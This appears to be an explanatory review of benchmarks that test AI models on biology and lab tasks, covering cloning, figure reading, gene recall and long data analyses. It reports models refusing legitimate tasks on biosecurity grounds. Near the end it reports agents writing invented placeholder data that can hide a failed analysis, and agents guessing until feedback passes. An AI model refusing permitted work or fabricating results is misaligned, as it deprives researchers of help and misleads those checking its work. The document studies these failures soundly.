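A single reference answer is of little use for marking a design. Suppose a biologist wants to copy one gene out of a plasmid. She needs a primer on each side of the gene, and each primer could start at any of 30 positions. That makes 900 possible pairs, many of which would work. An answer key with only one pair would mark all the others wrong.

For such questions, Laurent and colleagues wrote programs that simulate the proposed design. A program finds where each primer matches the plasmid, works out which stretch of DNA the reaction would copy, and checks whether it is the stretch specified in the task. Any primer pair that would copy the correct stretch passes.

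The same method works for a whole cloning plan, which describes how to cut or copy pieces of DNA and join them into a new plasmid. The model writes its plan in a simple formal language that lists the DNA, the enzymes and the steps. The program performs the steps in order on the sequences and compares the final product with the one the task requires. A plan can therefore pass even if it uses a route that the question writer never considered. Because each step uses the product of the previous one, a mistake near the start usually makes the whole plan fail.

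LABBench2 has only 14 cloning tasks, so each is worth seven percentage points and the best score amounts to five tasks solved. Refusals also lower scores substantially. In the Inspect Evals rerun, GPT-5.2 solved four tasks but refused about 40% of them on biosecurity grounds, so it solved about half of those it attempted. A refusal lowers the score as much as a bad plan does, but a biologist can see at once that a model has refused.

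### Why scores fell from LAB-Bench

Laurent and colleagues compared the same models on both benchmarks. In every type of task that the two share, accuracy was lower on LABBench2, by 26 to 46 percentage points. They attribute the drop to LABBench2's more realistic tasks, in which the model has to write its own answer and often find the material itself.

This is plausible, but the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed, because most of the questions are new as well. Part of the fall comes from the loss of lucky guesses. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options scores 70%, so removing the options would lower its score by ten points. Removing them also lowers the score of a model that can recognise the right answer but not produce it, as happened with the photographs of organisms in Bio-VQA. The higher LAB-Bench scores probably overstated how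 useful the models were, since a biologist with a real question rarely has four options to choose from.

### One question asked three ways

Each figure question comes in three versions, which give the model the figure as an image, the whole paper as a PDF, or only the question. According to *LABBench2* (Laurent, 2026), which announced the benchmark, the three versions are meant to separate retrieval failures from other failures.

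GPT-5.2 had the best score on all three versions. Out of 101 questions, it answered 67 correctly when given the image, 65 when given the paper and 43 when given neither. The drop of two when it had to find the figure within the paper could easily be chance. The further drop of 22 when it also had to find the paper is too large to be chance. It failed 34 questions even with the image, so roughly 34 of its 58 failures in the hardest version were failures of reading and 22 were failures of retrieval. This assumes that it would also fail those 34 questions without the image.

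Laurent and colleagues emphasise retrieval, since scores drop most when the model has to find the source. But even with perfect retrieval, GPT-5.2 would still get about a third of the figure questions wrong. On table questions, the best scores are 95% when the model is given the image, 88% when it is given the paper and 70% when it is given neither. These scores come from three different models, so the differences are only a rough guide to the effect of retrieval, but reading a table is clearly close to solved, while finding the right one is still a problem.

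"Retrieval" here covers both finding the right paper and getting at its contents. Models score 85% on questions about a paper's text, so they usually find the right paper. But they may not be able to read all of it, because a search tool may return the text without the images, and some papers are behind a paywall. Laurent and colleagues likewise say that models can find papers but have trouble getting at the information inside them. Results on the three versions cannot show whether a model found the wrong paper or found the right one but couldn't see its figures.

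### What tools repaired

On Edison Scientific's leaderboard, GPT-5.2 averaged 34.5% across the benchmark without tools and 60.9% with them, the highest average of any model. The tools were mainly web search and code execution. The other four models gained 15 to 20 points with tools. The runs with tools also used a high setting for reasoning effort, so longer reasoning may account for some of the improvement.

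Tools helped most with finding text in papers, patents and trial records. They also helped with calculations, such as the share of G and C bases in a DNA sequence. On sequence tasks, they nearly removed the differences between models.

The models still had difficulty with database questions, which require finding the right record, often among several with similar names, and extracting one exact value from it. Questions about supplementary files were even harder. Laurent and colleagues suggest this is because the files come in varied formats, including PDFs, spreadsheets and images. On sequence questions, the models did about equally well whether the sequence was in the question or in a file, but very poorly when they had to fetch it from a database.

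Tools also did not fix the handling of exact subsequences. All the models scored lowest on tasks that involve one specific stretch of a longer sequence, such as designing primers or identifying the amino acid at a given position in a protein. They did better on questions about a sequence as a whole, such as how repetitive it is. The overall sequence score does not show this difference. Biologists use dedicated software for such work, and Laurent and colleagues expect that models would benefit from it too.

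### Scores since March 2026

Newer models score much higher overall. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a document released with that model in August, gives LABBench2 scores of 82.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 81.2% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 80.1% for Claude Sonnet 5. It does not break these scores down by type of task.

The totals imply that the best scores on at least some of the benchmark's weakest parts have risen since March, provided that Google DeepMind used the whole benchmark. Edison Scientific's leaderboard has 15 parts, because it counts the three versions of the figure and table questions separately. If the best scores on the six weakest parts (cloning, supplements, figures with nothing supplied, sequences, databases and planted errors) had stayed the same while the other nine rose to 100%, the average would be only about 78%. The totals are much less impressive if Google DeepMind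 used mainly the versions that supply the figure or the sequence.

By March, models could find text in papers, patents and trial records, and could read tables from images. It is unclear whether they have since become as good at working with databases and supplements.

### BenchBench-Cloning

Fourteen tasks are too few to say much about cloning. Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues published a larger test, *BenchBench-Cloning*, in October 2026. Most of the team works at Benchling, a company that makes electronic laboratory notebooks, and 50 of the 65 tasks come from notebooks on its platform. In these 50, an agent gets a description of the plasmid a scientist wants and up to eight starting plasmids, and has two hours to write a plan. It can run code and use standard design software but has no internet access.

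A simulator then carries out the plan. It supports 42 laboratory operations and checks the chemistry as well as the sequences, for example whether two ends of DNA can join. A plan passes only if it ends with a single product that has exactly the target sequence.

The 15 other tasks come mostly from published studies. The agent gets a scientific aim and has to decide which plasmids the experiment needs.

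GPT-6 Astra did best, with 30.6% overall, and the other seven systems scored between 8.6% and 22.2%. On the 50 planning tasks, where each system made ten attempts at each task, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 27% of attempts and solved 36 tasks at least once. It would have solved about 48 if its chance of success had been 27% on every task, so some tasks are much harder for it than others.

The ranking of the other systems depends on whether one counts single or repeated attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded more often than GPT-6.1 Sol (19.0% against 16.4%) but solved fewer tasks at least once (29 against 33). The number of tasks solved at least once matters only to a user who can tell which of ten plans would work.

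GPT-6 Astra failed in 365 attempts. In 246 of these, the simulator stopped because of the primers, and in 92 the plan did not end with a single product. Only five produced a wrong sequence. The model usually identified what to build, but the steps in its plan did not work together. A common mistake was choosing two primers that each matched the right place but could not work in the same reaction.

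These agents had a standard primer-design program, so access to dedicated software does not solve the problem by itself, although Laurent and colleagues' results might suggest that it does. The simulator also affects the count, because it reports only the first error and may reject some primer pairs that would work in a real laboratory.

As with LABBench2, refusals lowered some scores. Gemini 4 Argon refused in 104 of its 500 attempts at the planning tasks. It succeeded in 15% of all attempts, or 19% of those in which it did not refuse.

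In one of the 15 design tasks, the agents made an error that sequence checks alone would miss. They had to design a set of plasmids to measure how often a cell reads past a stop signal in a gene. Of the 39 sets they submitted, 38 contained four correct plasmids, but none contained the fifth, a control that rules out another explanation of the result. Several agents mentioned this explanation in their written answers but did not design a control for it. The marking program could detect the omission only because Sivakumar and colleagues had included the control in their reference solution.

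For ten of the design tasks, an LLM judge also marked the written plan. Across all systems, 142 attempts passed the program's checks, but the judge then failed 34 of these, usually because the plan did not give a complete route from the available materials to the product. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the systems tested, so it marked its own plans. Claude Mythos 5.1, as a second judge, agreed with 90% of the outcomes it marked and with 85.5% of those for GPT-6 Astra's own attempts. These figures do not show whether the disagreements favoured GPT-6 Astra. Self-marking does not affect the 50 planning tasks, because only the simulator marked them.

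Sivakumar and colleagues observe that a failed plan usually reads as complete and well reasoned, so it is most likely to mislead people with little laboratory experience. They did not test this on users, but it fits the errors they found, most of which a reader would miss without checking the reaction conditions.

### SciHorizon-Gene

In *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) used automatic marking to test models' knowledge of human genes. They generated more than 540,000 questions about over 190,000 genes from public databases, and tested 27 models on a sample of 2,710 questions. GPT-5 scored highest, with 61.9 out of 100. The study appeared in January 2026 and included no models newer than 2025.

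The total averages eight types of question, one of which is to write a short summary of what a gene does. A program scores the summary by its similarity to the one in the database. No model got more than 38 on this part, and BioMistral-7B, a small biomedical model with a total of 33.6, beat GPT-5 by 37.5 to 35.7. As with the pathway descriptions in MetaBench, similarity to a reference text hardly separates knowledgeable models from weak ones. This scoring method also lowers every total, so GPT-5's total of 61.9 is not the share of questions it got right.

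Huang and colleagues compared well-studied genes with genes whose symbols begin with LOC, a provisional label for predicted genes without a proper name. The models did substantially worse on the LOC genes, which few papers mention. This agrees with the results for poorly documented metabolites. The names themselves probably account for some of the gap, because a LOC number, unlike a name such as "insulin receptor", doesn't indicate what the gene does.

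Some questions had no recorded answer, so the model had to choose "no right answer". Newer and larger models generally did this more often, and they did it better for questions about a gene's alternative names than for questions about its chromosome. Huang and colleagues count any other choice as a hallucination. This is a little harsh for the chromosome questions, because every human gene has a location even if the database lacks it, so a model could give a correct answer and still be marked wrong.

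When a question had several right answers, the models tended to give incomplete lists, with precision almost always higher than recall. A user who checks each item on such a list may not notice that others are missing.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether models did better when given abstracts of relevant papers. One task was to describe a gene with terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for gene function. On this task, models given the abstracts found fewer of the right terms on average and added more unsupported ones. Finding the right source is therefore not always enough, because the model still has to convert what it reads into the required terms.

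The abstracts also made the gene summaries less similar to the reference on one of the two measures, but this was partly an artefact of the marking. In one example, GPT-4o's summary more than doubled in length and included further relevant details from the abstracts, but its similarity score fell from 0.225 to 0.185.

Training on biomedical text did not consistently improve scores. MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored 41.3, while the general model scored 47.8. Huang and colleagues suggest that biomedical papers and clinical notes contain little of the detailed information recorded in gene databases.

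LLMs are also better at recalling the parts of a system than at predicting its behaviour. *Test of Large Language Models Reveals Promise, Pitfalls for Biomedical Research* (Barney, 2026) reports that LLMs reproduced up to 65% of the known signalling reactions in heart cells but correctly predicted only 6% to 33% of the effects of disrupting them.

### What automatic marking leaves out

Automatic marking requires a clear definition of success, and biologists often start without one. One BenchBench-Cloning task is to design the smallest set of plasmids that can settle a question. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol designed eight plasmids every time and failed, while most of the other systems designed four and passed. The program could mark this only because the request specified the smallest set. If a biologist had asked for a good set, the best number would depend on her budget and on how much she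 trusted her earlier results. A colleague would ask her about both, but the agent in BenchBench-Cloning gets one request and cannot ask questions.

No one carries out the experiments in any of these tests. A plan that passes can still fail in the laboratory, because simulators do not account for bad reagents, cells that fail to grow or mixed-up tubes. A plan that fails the test may also work in the laboratory, since biologists often get an imperfect plan to work by adjusting it as they go. Neither Laurent and colleagues nor Sivakumar and colleagues report how often plans that pass their simulations succeed in the laboratory, so the relation between the scores and laboratory success is unknown.

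The scores also give little information about rarely studied species, because Laurent and colleagues do not break their results down by organism. They required each question to have one identifiable source and an answer that no other source contradicts, which probably excludes many obscure species for which the sources conflict or do not exist. The 85% score for finding papers may therefore be too high for research on obscure species, such as some freshwater snails.

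Finally, some questions have answers that no program can mark. Experts weigh reasons differently when deciding whether an unexpected result justifies another month of work, or whether the evidence is strong enough to publish a claim. Testers need a rubric to mark such answers, as in *LifeSciBench*.

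## Open-ended tasks marked against experts' criteria

LifeSciBench, which OpenAI and Tacit Labs published in June 2026, has 750 tasks of this kind. In one, a model has to use raw sequencing data to work out what a plasmid does, and in another it has to find the mistakes in a study of DNA methylation in liver disease. The model can search the web, but it gives one answer to one request and cannot ask the scientist for clarification. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real use almost always involves several exchanges.

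The 173 scientists who wrote the tasks all have a PhD and at least two years' experience in biotechnology or pharmaceutical companies. They also wrote the rubrics, which contain 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. Just over half the tasks require an attachment, and 79% require several steps of reasoning.

Each task went through at least two rounds of expert review and needed either an answer that reviewers could verify or at least 90% agreement among experts in the field. This makes the marking fairer, but it excludes questions on which experts disagree, which may be the ones where a biologist most wants advice. The tasks also lean towards drug discovery, so the scores are weak evidence of how assistants perform on little-studied organisms.

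### Partial credit and the pass mark

Suppose the snail biologist gives a model her egg counts from warm and cool tanks and asks whether warmth increases egg-laying. All the warm tanks happened to stand by a window. An expert might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Calculates the difference between warm and cool tanks correctly | 6 |
| Uses a statistical test that suits counts | 3 |
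| States how many tanks were in each group | 2 |
| Notices that all the warm tanks stood by the window | 4 |
| Concludes that light could explain the difference | 3 |
| Recommends a repeat with warm and cool tanks side by side | 2 |

An answer that gets the statistics right but overlooks the window scores 11 of the 20 points (55%) and fails. It loses nine points for that one oversight because the last two criteria depend on the window. An answer that gets everything right except the calculation scores 14 points (70%) and passes, even though its main number is wrong. The two answers have a mean score of 62.5% and a pass rate of 50%.

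Liu and colleagues tested five models:

| Model | Mean score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

OpenAI updated GPT-Rosalind, its specialised model for drug discovery, two weeks before it released the benchmark, according to Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026). The model's mean score is much higher than its pass rate because failed answers still earn points. A passing answer earns between 70% and 100% of the points. If 36.1% of answers passed and the overall mean was 57.6%, the failed answers must have averaged between 34% and 51%.

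The pass rate is also more sensitive to small improvements. GPT-Rosalind's mean score was 5.7 points (about a ninth) higher than GPT-5.5's, but its pass rate was 10.4 points (two fifths) higher, presumably because many of GPT-5.5's answers fell just short of 70%.

OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) gives GPT-Rosalind a pass rate of 71.1% on scientific communication, a category with only nine tasks. Since 71.1% of nine is not a whole number, the testers evidently ran each task several times. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half of the points on average but passed less than 20% of the time, so it fell short repeatedly on these tasks rather than giving one unlucky answer.

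OpenAI suggests that in such cases a model may miss a constraint, use the wrong evidence, leave a calculation incomplete or never reach a usable decision. It does not report how common each failure is. The type of failure matters because a user can often fill in a missing step, but an answer built on the wrong evidence may look complete.

### Where the models failed

GPT-Rosalind, the specialised model, passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks and 28.1% of those with attachments or links, compared with 29.9% and 21.9% for GPT-5.5. The gap between the two kinds of task was therefore 17 points for GPT-Rosalind and 8 for GPT-5.5. However, the two sets contain different tasks, and those with attachments may be harder in other ways too. LABBench2's figure questions are better evidence of how much an attachment adds to the difficulty, because the question stays the same.

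GPT-Rosalind also did poorly on tasks that require exact results. Its pass rate was 14.8% on tasks that require a number, 24.0% on those that require a sequence or chemical structure, and 27.3% on those that require a DNA construct. On constructs it was hardly better than GPT-5.5. OpenAI points out that these tasks may be marked more strictly, since a small calculation error can make an answer fail while a slightly vague explanation may still earn points. Strict marking is justified for sequences, however.

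The models did best at explaining and interpreting. GPT-Rosalind passed 57.7% of translation tasks, which connect laboratory findings to clinical use, compared with 30.7% of design tasks and 30.3% of analysis tasks. It scored 44.8% on tasks that require handling uncertainty and stating caveats, up from 29.3% for GPT-5.5.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came third overall but had the best score on 214 tasks. It won more often on some of the difficult tasks with exact outputs, so it may be the better model for some work with sequences.

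No model passed 171 of the tasks in any attempt. On another 90, even the best model passed less than 20% of the time. Design and analysis account for 61% of these 261 hard tasks. On 94 of them, at least one model averaged at least half of the points, so the models were often partly right. A task that no model passes may be too difficult, but its rubric may also be wrong or require things that a good answer would leave out.

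### What the criteria reward

Liu and colleagues published six tasks with all or part of their rubrics, and two of these tasks show how a rubric can differ from what the user wants. In one, a scientist asks whether experiments on mice with human immune cells in their brains are enough to support an antibody against Alzheimer's disease, and what the limitations are. Only five of the rubric's 72 points are for concluding that the evidence is insufficient, and 67 are for ten specific limitations.

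An answer that listed all ten limitations but reached the wrong conclusion would score 93%, though this is unlikely in practice because a model that identified all the limitations would probably draw the right conclusion. It seems quite likely that a model would reach the right conclusion but give only the five limitations worth the most points. That answer would score 68% and fail, although many scientists would be happy with it.

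In the other task, the model must recommend the one or two most promising targeted therapies for a cancer patient and report figures for the recommended targets, but the rubric awards points for five targets. Liu and colleagues show the full criteria for only one target. If the omitted criteria carry the same points as the matching ones for that target, the rubric has 100 points, and an answer that covered only the best two targets could earn at most 73. Reviewers were supposed to remove requirements that were not in the question.

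A rubric can also deduct points, but none of the published criteria do, so a fabricated reference would not lower the score of an otherwise complete answer. Long answers also have an advantage because they have more chances to meet a criterion. These six tasks out of 750 may not be typical, although Liu and colleagues presumably chose good ones.

Liu and colleagues do not report a human baseline, so GPT-Rosalind's pass rate of 36.1% does not show how far it is from expert performance. With 25 criteria per task, a competent scientist who wrote a short answer could easily score below 70%.

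### Whether the marks are accurate

A separate group of 453 reviewers, nearly all with doctorates, assessed the tasks. In 98.3% of cases they agreed that a task was realistic, and in 96.5% that it rested on appropriate evidence or expert consensus. OpenAI's announcement puts strong agreement that the tasks were realistic at 90.4% and the preprint puts it at 86.8%, but the difference matters little. The reviewers' approval of the tasks is not evidence that the models' answers were marked correctly.

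Liu and colleagues describe checking the automated scores against those of independent experts, who marked a sample of answers with the same rubrics. They write that they report the correlation, the average error and how often the two agreed on a pass, but none of these figures appear in the preprint. It also does not name the model or program that did the marking.

Random marking errors would mostly cancel out in the mean score, but consistently high or low marking would shift it. GPT-Rosalind and GPT-5.5 differed by about six points in mean score and ten in pass rate, so as a rough estimate, a judge that gave every answer six points too many might raise the pass rate by about ten points. The ranking would stay the same if the judge overmarked all the models equally, but it might change if the judge gave higher marks to one developer's style, and three of the five models come from OpenAI,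 which also built the test.

The five models are also older than GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, so today's best models would probably score higher. OpenAI's next biology benchmark gives some idea of how fast scores can rise.

### Raw results from the bench

OpenAI released BioBasicsBench on 6 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, it has 100 routine tasks that require an agent to interpret raw experimental data. Everyday laboratory work includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Benchmarks that use figures from papers may miss these, because scientists select their clearest images for publication.

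*AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, reports that OpenAI took the tasks from real experiments with the help of Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. The agent receives pictures of gels or bacterial colony plates, microscope images or instrument readings, and has to interpret them, spot errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. DeepTech reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the points on average, compared with 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, when both could use a large amount of reasoning. A gain of 23 points on the same 100 tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance.

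These are mean scores, not pass rates. OpenAI cautions that the higher score does not mean the model can make reliable judgements in the laboratory. It says the model needs to improve at interpreting images, checking controls and taking the experimental context into account.

Two of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes illustrate these problems. In one task, it had to use a gel to choose a bacterial colony that carried the right DNA. It distinguished two patterns of bands but mixed up what they meant, so it picked the wrong colony. In the other, it overcounted the colonies on a plate by about 12%.

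The counting error is larger than it looks, because the model missed some real colonies and counted some empty spots, and these mistakes partly cancelled out. If a plate had 100 colonies, a model that missed 10 and counted 22 empty spots would report 112. Even so, the total might be good enough for some purposes, since a count of about 100 varies by roughly 10% from plate to plate by chance alone. Choosing the wrong colony is worse, because researchers might not notice the mistake until a later experiment failed.

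### Choosing the next experiment

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested whether agents can decide what to do next after reading results. Their company, Gamow Labs, has no connection with FutureHouse's LAB-Bench. The 20 tasks come from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. In each task, an agent gets the records that existed just before a real decision and has to commit to the next step. Each task has 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided, 406 in total.

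GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Grok 4.7 scored 29.6%, Muse Spark 1.3 28.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 18.4%. With so few tasks, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 34% to 48%, so the top two models are tied. Claude Opus 5.5 took about 35 minutes per task, seven times as long as GPT-6 Astra.

The scores are low partly because Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model solved easily. They also treat the laboratory's decision as the right one, although another good laboratory might have chosen differently. They write that only human experts do this kind of work reliably today, but their announcement gives no human score.

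The agents met 47% of the criteria that required them to identify something, such as what a measurement represents, but only 21% of those that required a choice or a ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The best agent scored 9% on the 70 criteria about experimental design. Reilly and colleagues conclude that agents interpret earlier experiments well but rarely choose the right next one.

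The evidence for this conclusion is limited, despite the number of criteria. Only 61 criteria belong to design tasks, which at 20 to 22 per task means three tasks. Thirteen of the other tasks are about analysis and four are about reviewing. GPT-6 Astra met 52% of the 23 criteria about a task's central decision, so it is not bad at every kind of decision. Its weakness seems to be in designing experiments and putting them in order.

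The agents also tended to make the same mistakes. All five failed the same 182 of the 406 criteria, compared with about 59 expected if their failures had been independent. Some of this overlap arises because some criteria are harder than others, and a few may be unreasonable. But the overlap still suggests that agreement between two models is weak evidence that a plan is right.

DeepTech describes similar behaviour in a test of chemistry experiments, AI Scientists' Last Exam, in which seven models controlled equipment in two automated laboratories. Partway through some runs, the testers secretly made the equipment dispense the wrong amounts of liquid. Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and concluded that the system had changed. But it kept combining data from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi also noticed the inconsistency but treated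 it as noise and never recovered. Across all models, 12 of the 20 disturbed runs got back to the target.

### The effect of one-sentence hints

When no agent meets a criterion, the criterion may be unreasonable. To check this, Reilly and colleagues took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task. The sentence pointed GPT-6 Astra towards evidence it already had, without giving the answer. It then got all five decisions right. Its scores for the five tasks rose as follows:

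| Subject of the task | Without hint | With hint |
|---|---|---|
| Drug response | 20% | 75% |
| Chromosome structure | 23% | 64% |
| Newly made RNA | 50% | 82% |
| Gene regulation | 35% | 60% |
| Preparing DNA for sequencing | 35% | 40% |

These five decisions could therefore have been made correctly from the records. This check is useful, and LifeSciBench has no equivalent for the 171 tasks that no model passed. However, the check covers only a small part of the 182 criteria that every agent failed.

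Reilly and colleagues also conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but do not reliably recall it. The drug-response task supports the first part of this conclusion. One compound strongly activated a signalling pathway in dying cells, and nobody had tested whether the pathway caused the deaths. Four of the five agents knew enough biology to design an experiment that would test this, although they ranked it second.

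It is less clear that recall was the problem, because the agents had already thought of the right experiment. The hint told GPT-6 Astra to prioritise an experiment that could separate causes from side effects. Knowing that this should come first is a large part of the judgement the task is meant to measure, so the hint supplied some of that judgement as well as directing attention.

The model's score on this task rose from 4 of 20 points to 15, which also shows how strongly the criteria depend on one another. A single wrong ranking may have lost the model 11 points, so counting failed criteria overstates the number of separate mistakes.

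Without a hint, all five agents in the sequencing task preferred the sample with the larger typical fragment and overlooked signs that some of its DNA remained uncut. With the hint, GPT-6 Astra switched to the laboratory's choice, but it met only one more criterion overall because little else in its reasoning improved.

All five results are unlikely to be luck. Even if GPT-6 Astra had a 50% chance of getting each decision right on a second attempt without help, it would get all five right only about 3% of the time. But five successes are too few to show how often hints work. If hints worked 70% of the time, all five would still succeed about one time in six.

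Each task was run only once in the main test and once with hints, so repeated runs would give a firmer result. A comparison with equally specific hints about irrelevant evidence would show whether the content of the hint matters or whether any prompt to look again would work as well. The hint writers also knew what the laboratory had decided, whereas a biologist who asks a model what to do next usually does not know which evidence is decisive.

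## Long data analyses carried out by AI agents

Suppose the snail biologist has sequenced RNA from snails in warm and cool tanks and wants to know which biological pathways respond to warmth. She gives the raw data to an agent, which has to discard poor-quality reads, match the rest to the snail's genome, count the reads for each gene, find the genes whose activity differs between the tanks, and work out which pathways those genes belong to. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). It would get ten such steps right 35% of the time.

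This calculation assumes that all the steps are equally hard, that errors at different steps are independent, that any error spoils the final result, and that nobody corrects errors. None of this is quite true. An agent that repairs half of its errors is in effect right 95% of the time at each step, which gives 77% for five steps. If errors cluster in the same runs because some datasets confuse the agent throughout, more runs are free of errors, and the figure could be as high as 90%. A few miscounted genes may also leave the list of pathways unchanged.

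Testers therefore have to measure how much errors build up in practice. Most LifeSciBench tasks involve several steps, but tests in which an agent works for hours and hands over a series of files show this build-up in more detail.

### How BixBench3 works

In *BixBench3*, which Edison Scientific published in August 2026, an agent has to reproduce 138 output files from 20 published studies, starting from an average of 67 GB of raw data per study. The studies cover topics from birdsong to misidentified species of horsehair worm. The instructions name the tools and settings, so the agent does not have to decide how to do the analysis, and it has up to 24 hours. In an earlier version, BixBench, an agent answers questions about 54 analysis scenarios in its own words or by multiple choice, according to *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026).

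The Edison team tested 13 models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 0.48, meaning that on average 48% of its files for a study were close enough to the published ones. Kimi K3 scored 0.47, GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 0.46, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.00. With only 20 tasks, the order of the top four could easily be due to chance.

A program grades each file by comparing it with the published one. For a table of gene activity, it scores how well the genes match, how well the samples match and how closely the values agree, each from 0 to 1. The file passes if the product of the three scores is at least 0.80.

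| Genes | Samples | Values | File score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.81 | Pass |
| 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.79 | Fail |

The two files are almost equally good. Multiplying the scores also makes the test stricter for files scored on more measures. A table that scores 0.92 on all three measures gets 0.78 overall and fails, while a gene list, which the program scores only on its names, would pass with 0.92.

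To choose the pass mark, the team asked experts to rate 25 files, all produced by GLM 5.2, on a scale of 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 meant that any differences from the published file did not change its main interpretation. The files rated 4 or 5 had an average score of 0.80, which became the pass mark.

The benchmark's minimum passing score, 0.80, is the average score of the files that the experts accepted. This is an odd choice because the benchmark would fail any accepted file that scored below the average, which would be about half of them if the scores were spread evenly around it. Some bad files may also pass, since the scores agreed well but not perfectly with the ratings (a rank correlation of 0.76). On balance, the threshold probably makes the agents look worse than the experts would judge them, but 25 files from one model are too few to estimate by how much.

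### Whether errors build up

Of the 138 files, 56 come directly from the raw data, 44 are two steps away, and 38 are three or more steps away. The pass rates for these three groups, averaged over the models, were 0.30, 0.44 and 0.24. If each step had a 30% chance of success and depended entirely on the one before, the rates would instead have been 0.30, 0.09 and about 0.03.

The rise from the first step to the second probably has several causes. The steps produce different kinds of files, and a first-step file is often a large table of counts that must match on genes, samples and values. The studies also contribute different numbers of files at each step, so the second group may contain more files from easy studies. A file that narrowly fails may still be good enough for the next step, as when a count table that scores 0.79 could lead to the right list of genes.

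The drop at three or more steps fits with errors building up, and it was statistically significant for six of the 13 models. But an agent that stops early is most likely to leave the last files unwritten, and a missing file scores zero, so some of the drop may come from unfinished work rather than inherited errors. It would help to know how often a file passes when the file it depends on passed, and how often it passes when that earlier file failed.

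In *OmicsBench*, Shaked and Nagisetty (2026) tested dependent steps more directly. They divided 97 analyses based on published studies into 662 steps and gave an agent one step at a time within a single session. They marked each answer separately, with partial credit. They tested 14 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets the model run code and use files.

Mean scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.57. Every combination's score fell by 0.06 to 0.12 from the first step to the second, and every combination scored lower on steps that used its earlier answers than on other steps. This is better evidence that errors build up than the *BixBench3* results, although dependent steps may also be harder in themselves. Giving some agents the correct earlier answers would separate the two explanations.

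In a second round, agents were told when an answer had scored below 0.7 and could make up to three attempts. This raised their mean scores by 0.09 to 0.13. Shaked and Nagisetty treat the gain as an upper limit on how much feedback helps, because an agent can adjust its answer until it passes without correcting the analysis. On steps with a fixed set of options, agents tended to guess until they ran out. When these steps were excluded, still only 22% to 34% of steps reached 0.7 within three attempts, compared with 15% to 24% on the first attempt.

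### Data size and spending

Agents did much worse on the largest datasets in *BixBench3*. Their average score was 0.37 on studies with less than 50 GB of raw data, 0.34 on those with 50 to 100 GB, and 0.10 on those with more than 100 GB. Large files take longer to process, so an agent that makes a mistake has less time to start again. The effect of size is hard to isolate because there are 20 studies and they also differ in other ways.

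Scores also varied by field, with agents doing best on microbiology, evolution and ecology, and immunology, and worst on neuroscience and cell biology. The 20 studies covered nine fields, or about two per field, so a single difficult study could produce such a difference. The pattern is still mildly encouraging for biologists who study obscure organisms, because an agent that has the data needs to remember less about the species, and models failed to remember such facts in the tests of recall.

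An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43, and the most expensive cost $525. Spending more did not reliably improve results. Kimi K3 came second and cost about 58% less than models with similar scores. Models that scored at least 0.40 used an average of 28 to 179 million tokens per task, while weaker models used 8 to 285 million. However, very cheap models did badly, and the cheapest, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, scored 0.00.

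Shaked and Nagisetty similarly found that Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 12 times as much as MiniMax-M3 and scored only 0.01 higher. These comparisons are between models, so they do not rule out that a given model would do better with more time or money. A run can also be long because the agent is stuck and keeps using tokens.

### What went wrong in the runs

The Edison team had an LLM judge, GPT-5.5, examine all 260 runs and label each with any of ten errors for which it found concrete evidence.

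| Error | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Setup failure | Could not get the software or reference data to work |
| Misread input | Confused samples or misunderstood the type of data |
| Wrong method | Replaced the prescribed method with another |
| Wrong settings | Used the right method with the wrong parameters or comparisons |
| Incomplete data | Left out samples, conditions or measurements |
| Wrong format | Gave files the wrong names, columns or units |
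| Placeholder data | Wrote invented, empty or formula-generated values |
| Early stop | Finished before writing all the files |
| Inefficient work | Wasted time, for example by repeating completed steps |
| Retry loop | Repeated a failing attempt without finding out why it failed |

The three best models received 31 to 51 failure labels each over 20 runs, and the two worst received 102 to 117. Stopping early and repeating failed attempts were most strongly associated with low scores. Both were about twice as common in the worst quarter of runs as in runs overall. In the best quarter, only one of 65 runs stopped early and none got stuck repeating failed attempts. The judge, which was also one of the models under test, was given the scores before it assigned the labels, and this probably strengthened the association.

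Wrong settings were less common in the worst runs than elsewhere, because an agent has to get fairly far before it can misconfigure a method. As agents improve, fewer runs will probably crash, and wrong settings will probably make up a larger share of the errors. The drawback is that a run with wrong settings still produces a full set of plausible files.

Placeholder data are especially dangerous because they are fabricated. The snail biologist notices a missing pathway file at once, but a gene activity table that the agent has filled with invented values has the right name and columns, and the next step runs on it as usual. *BixBench3* detects such files by comparing them with published results, which she does not have for her snails. The placeholder label covers both values that an agent openly describes as dummies and values that hide a failed analysis, so it does not measure how often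 agents conceal a failure.

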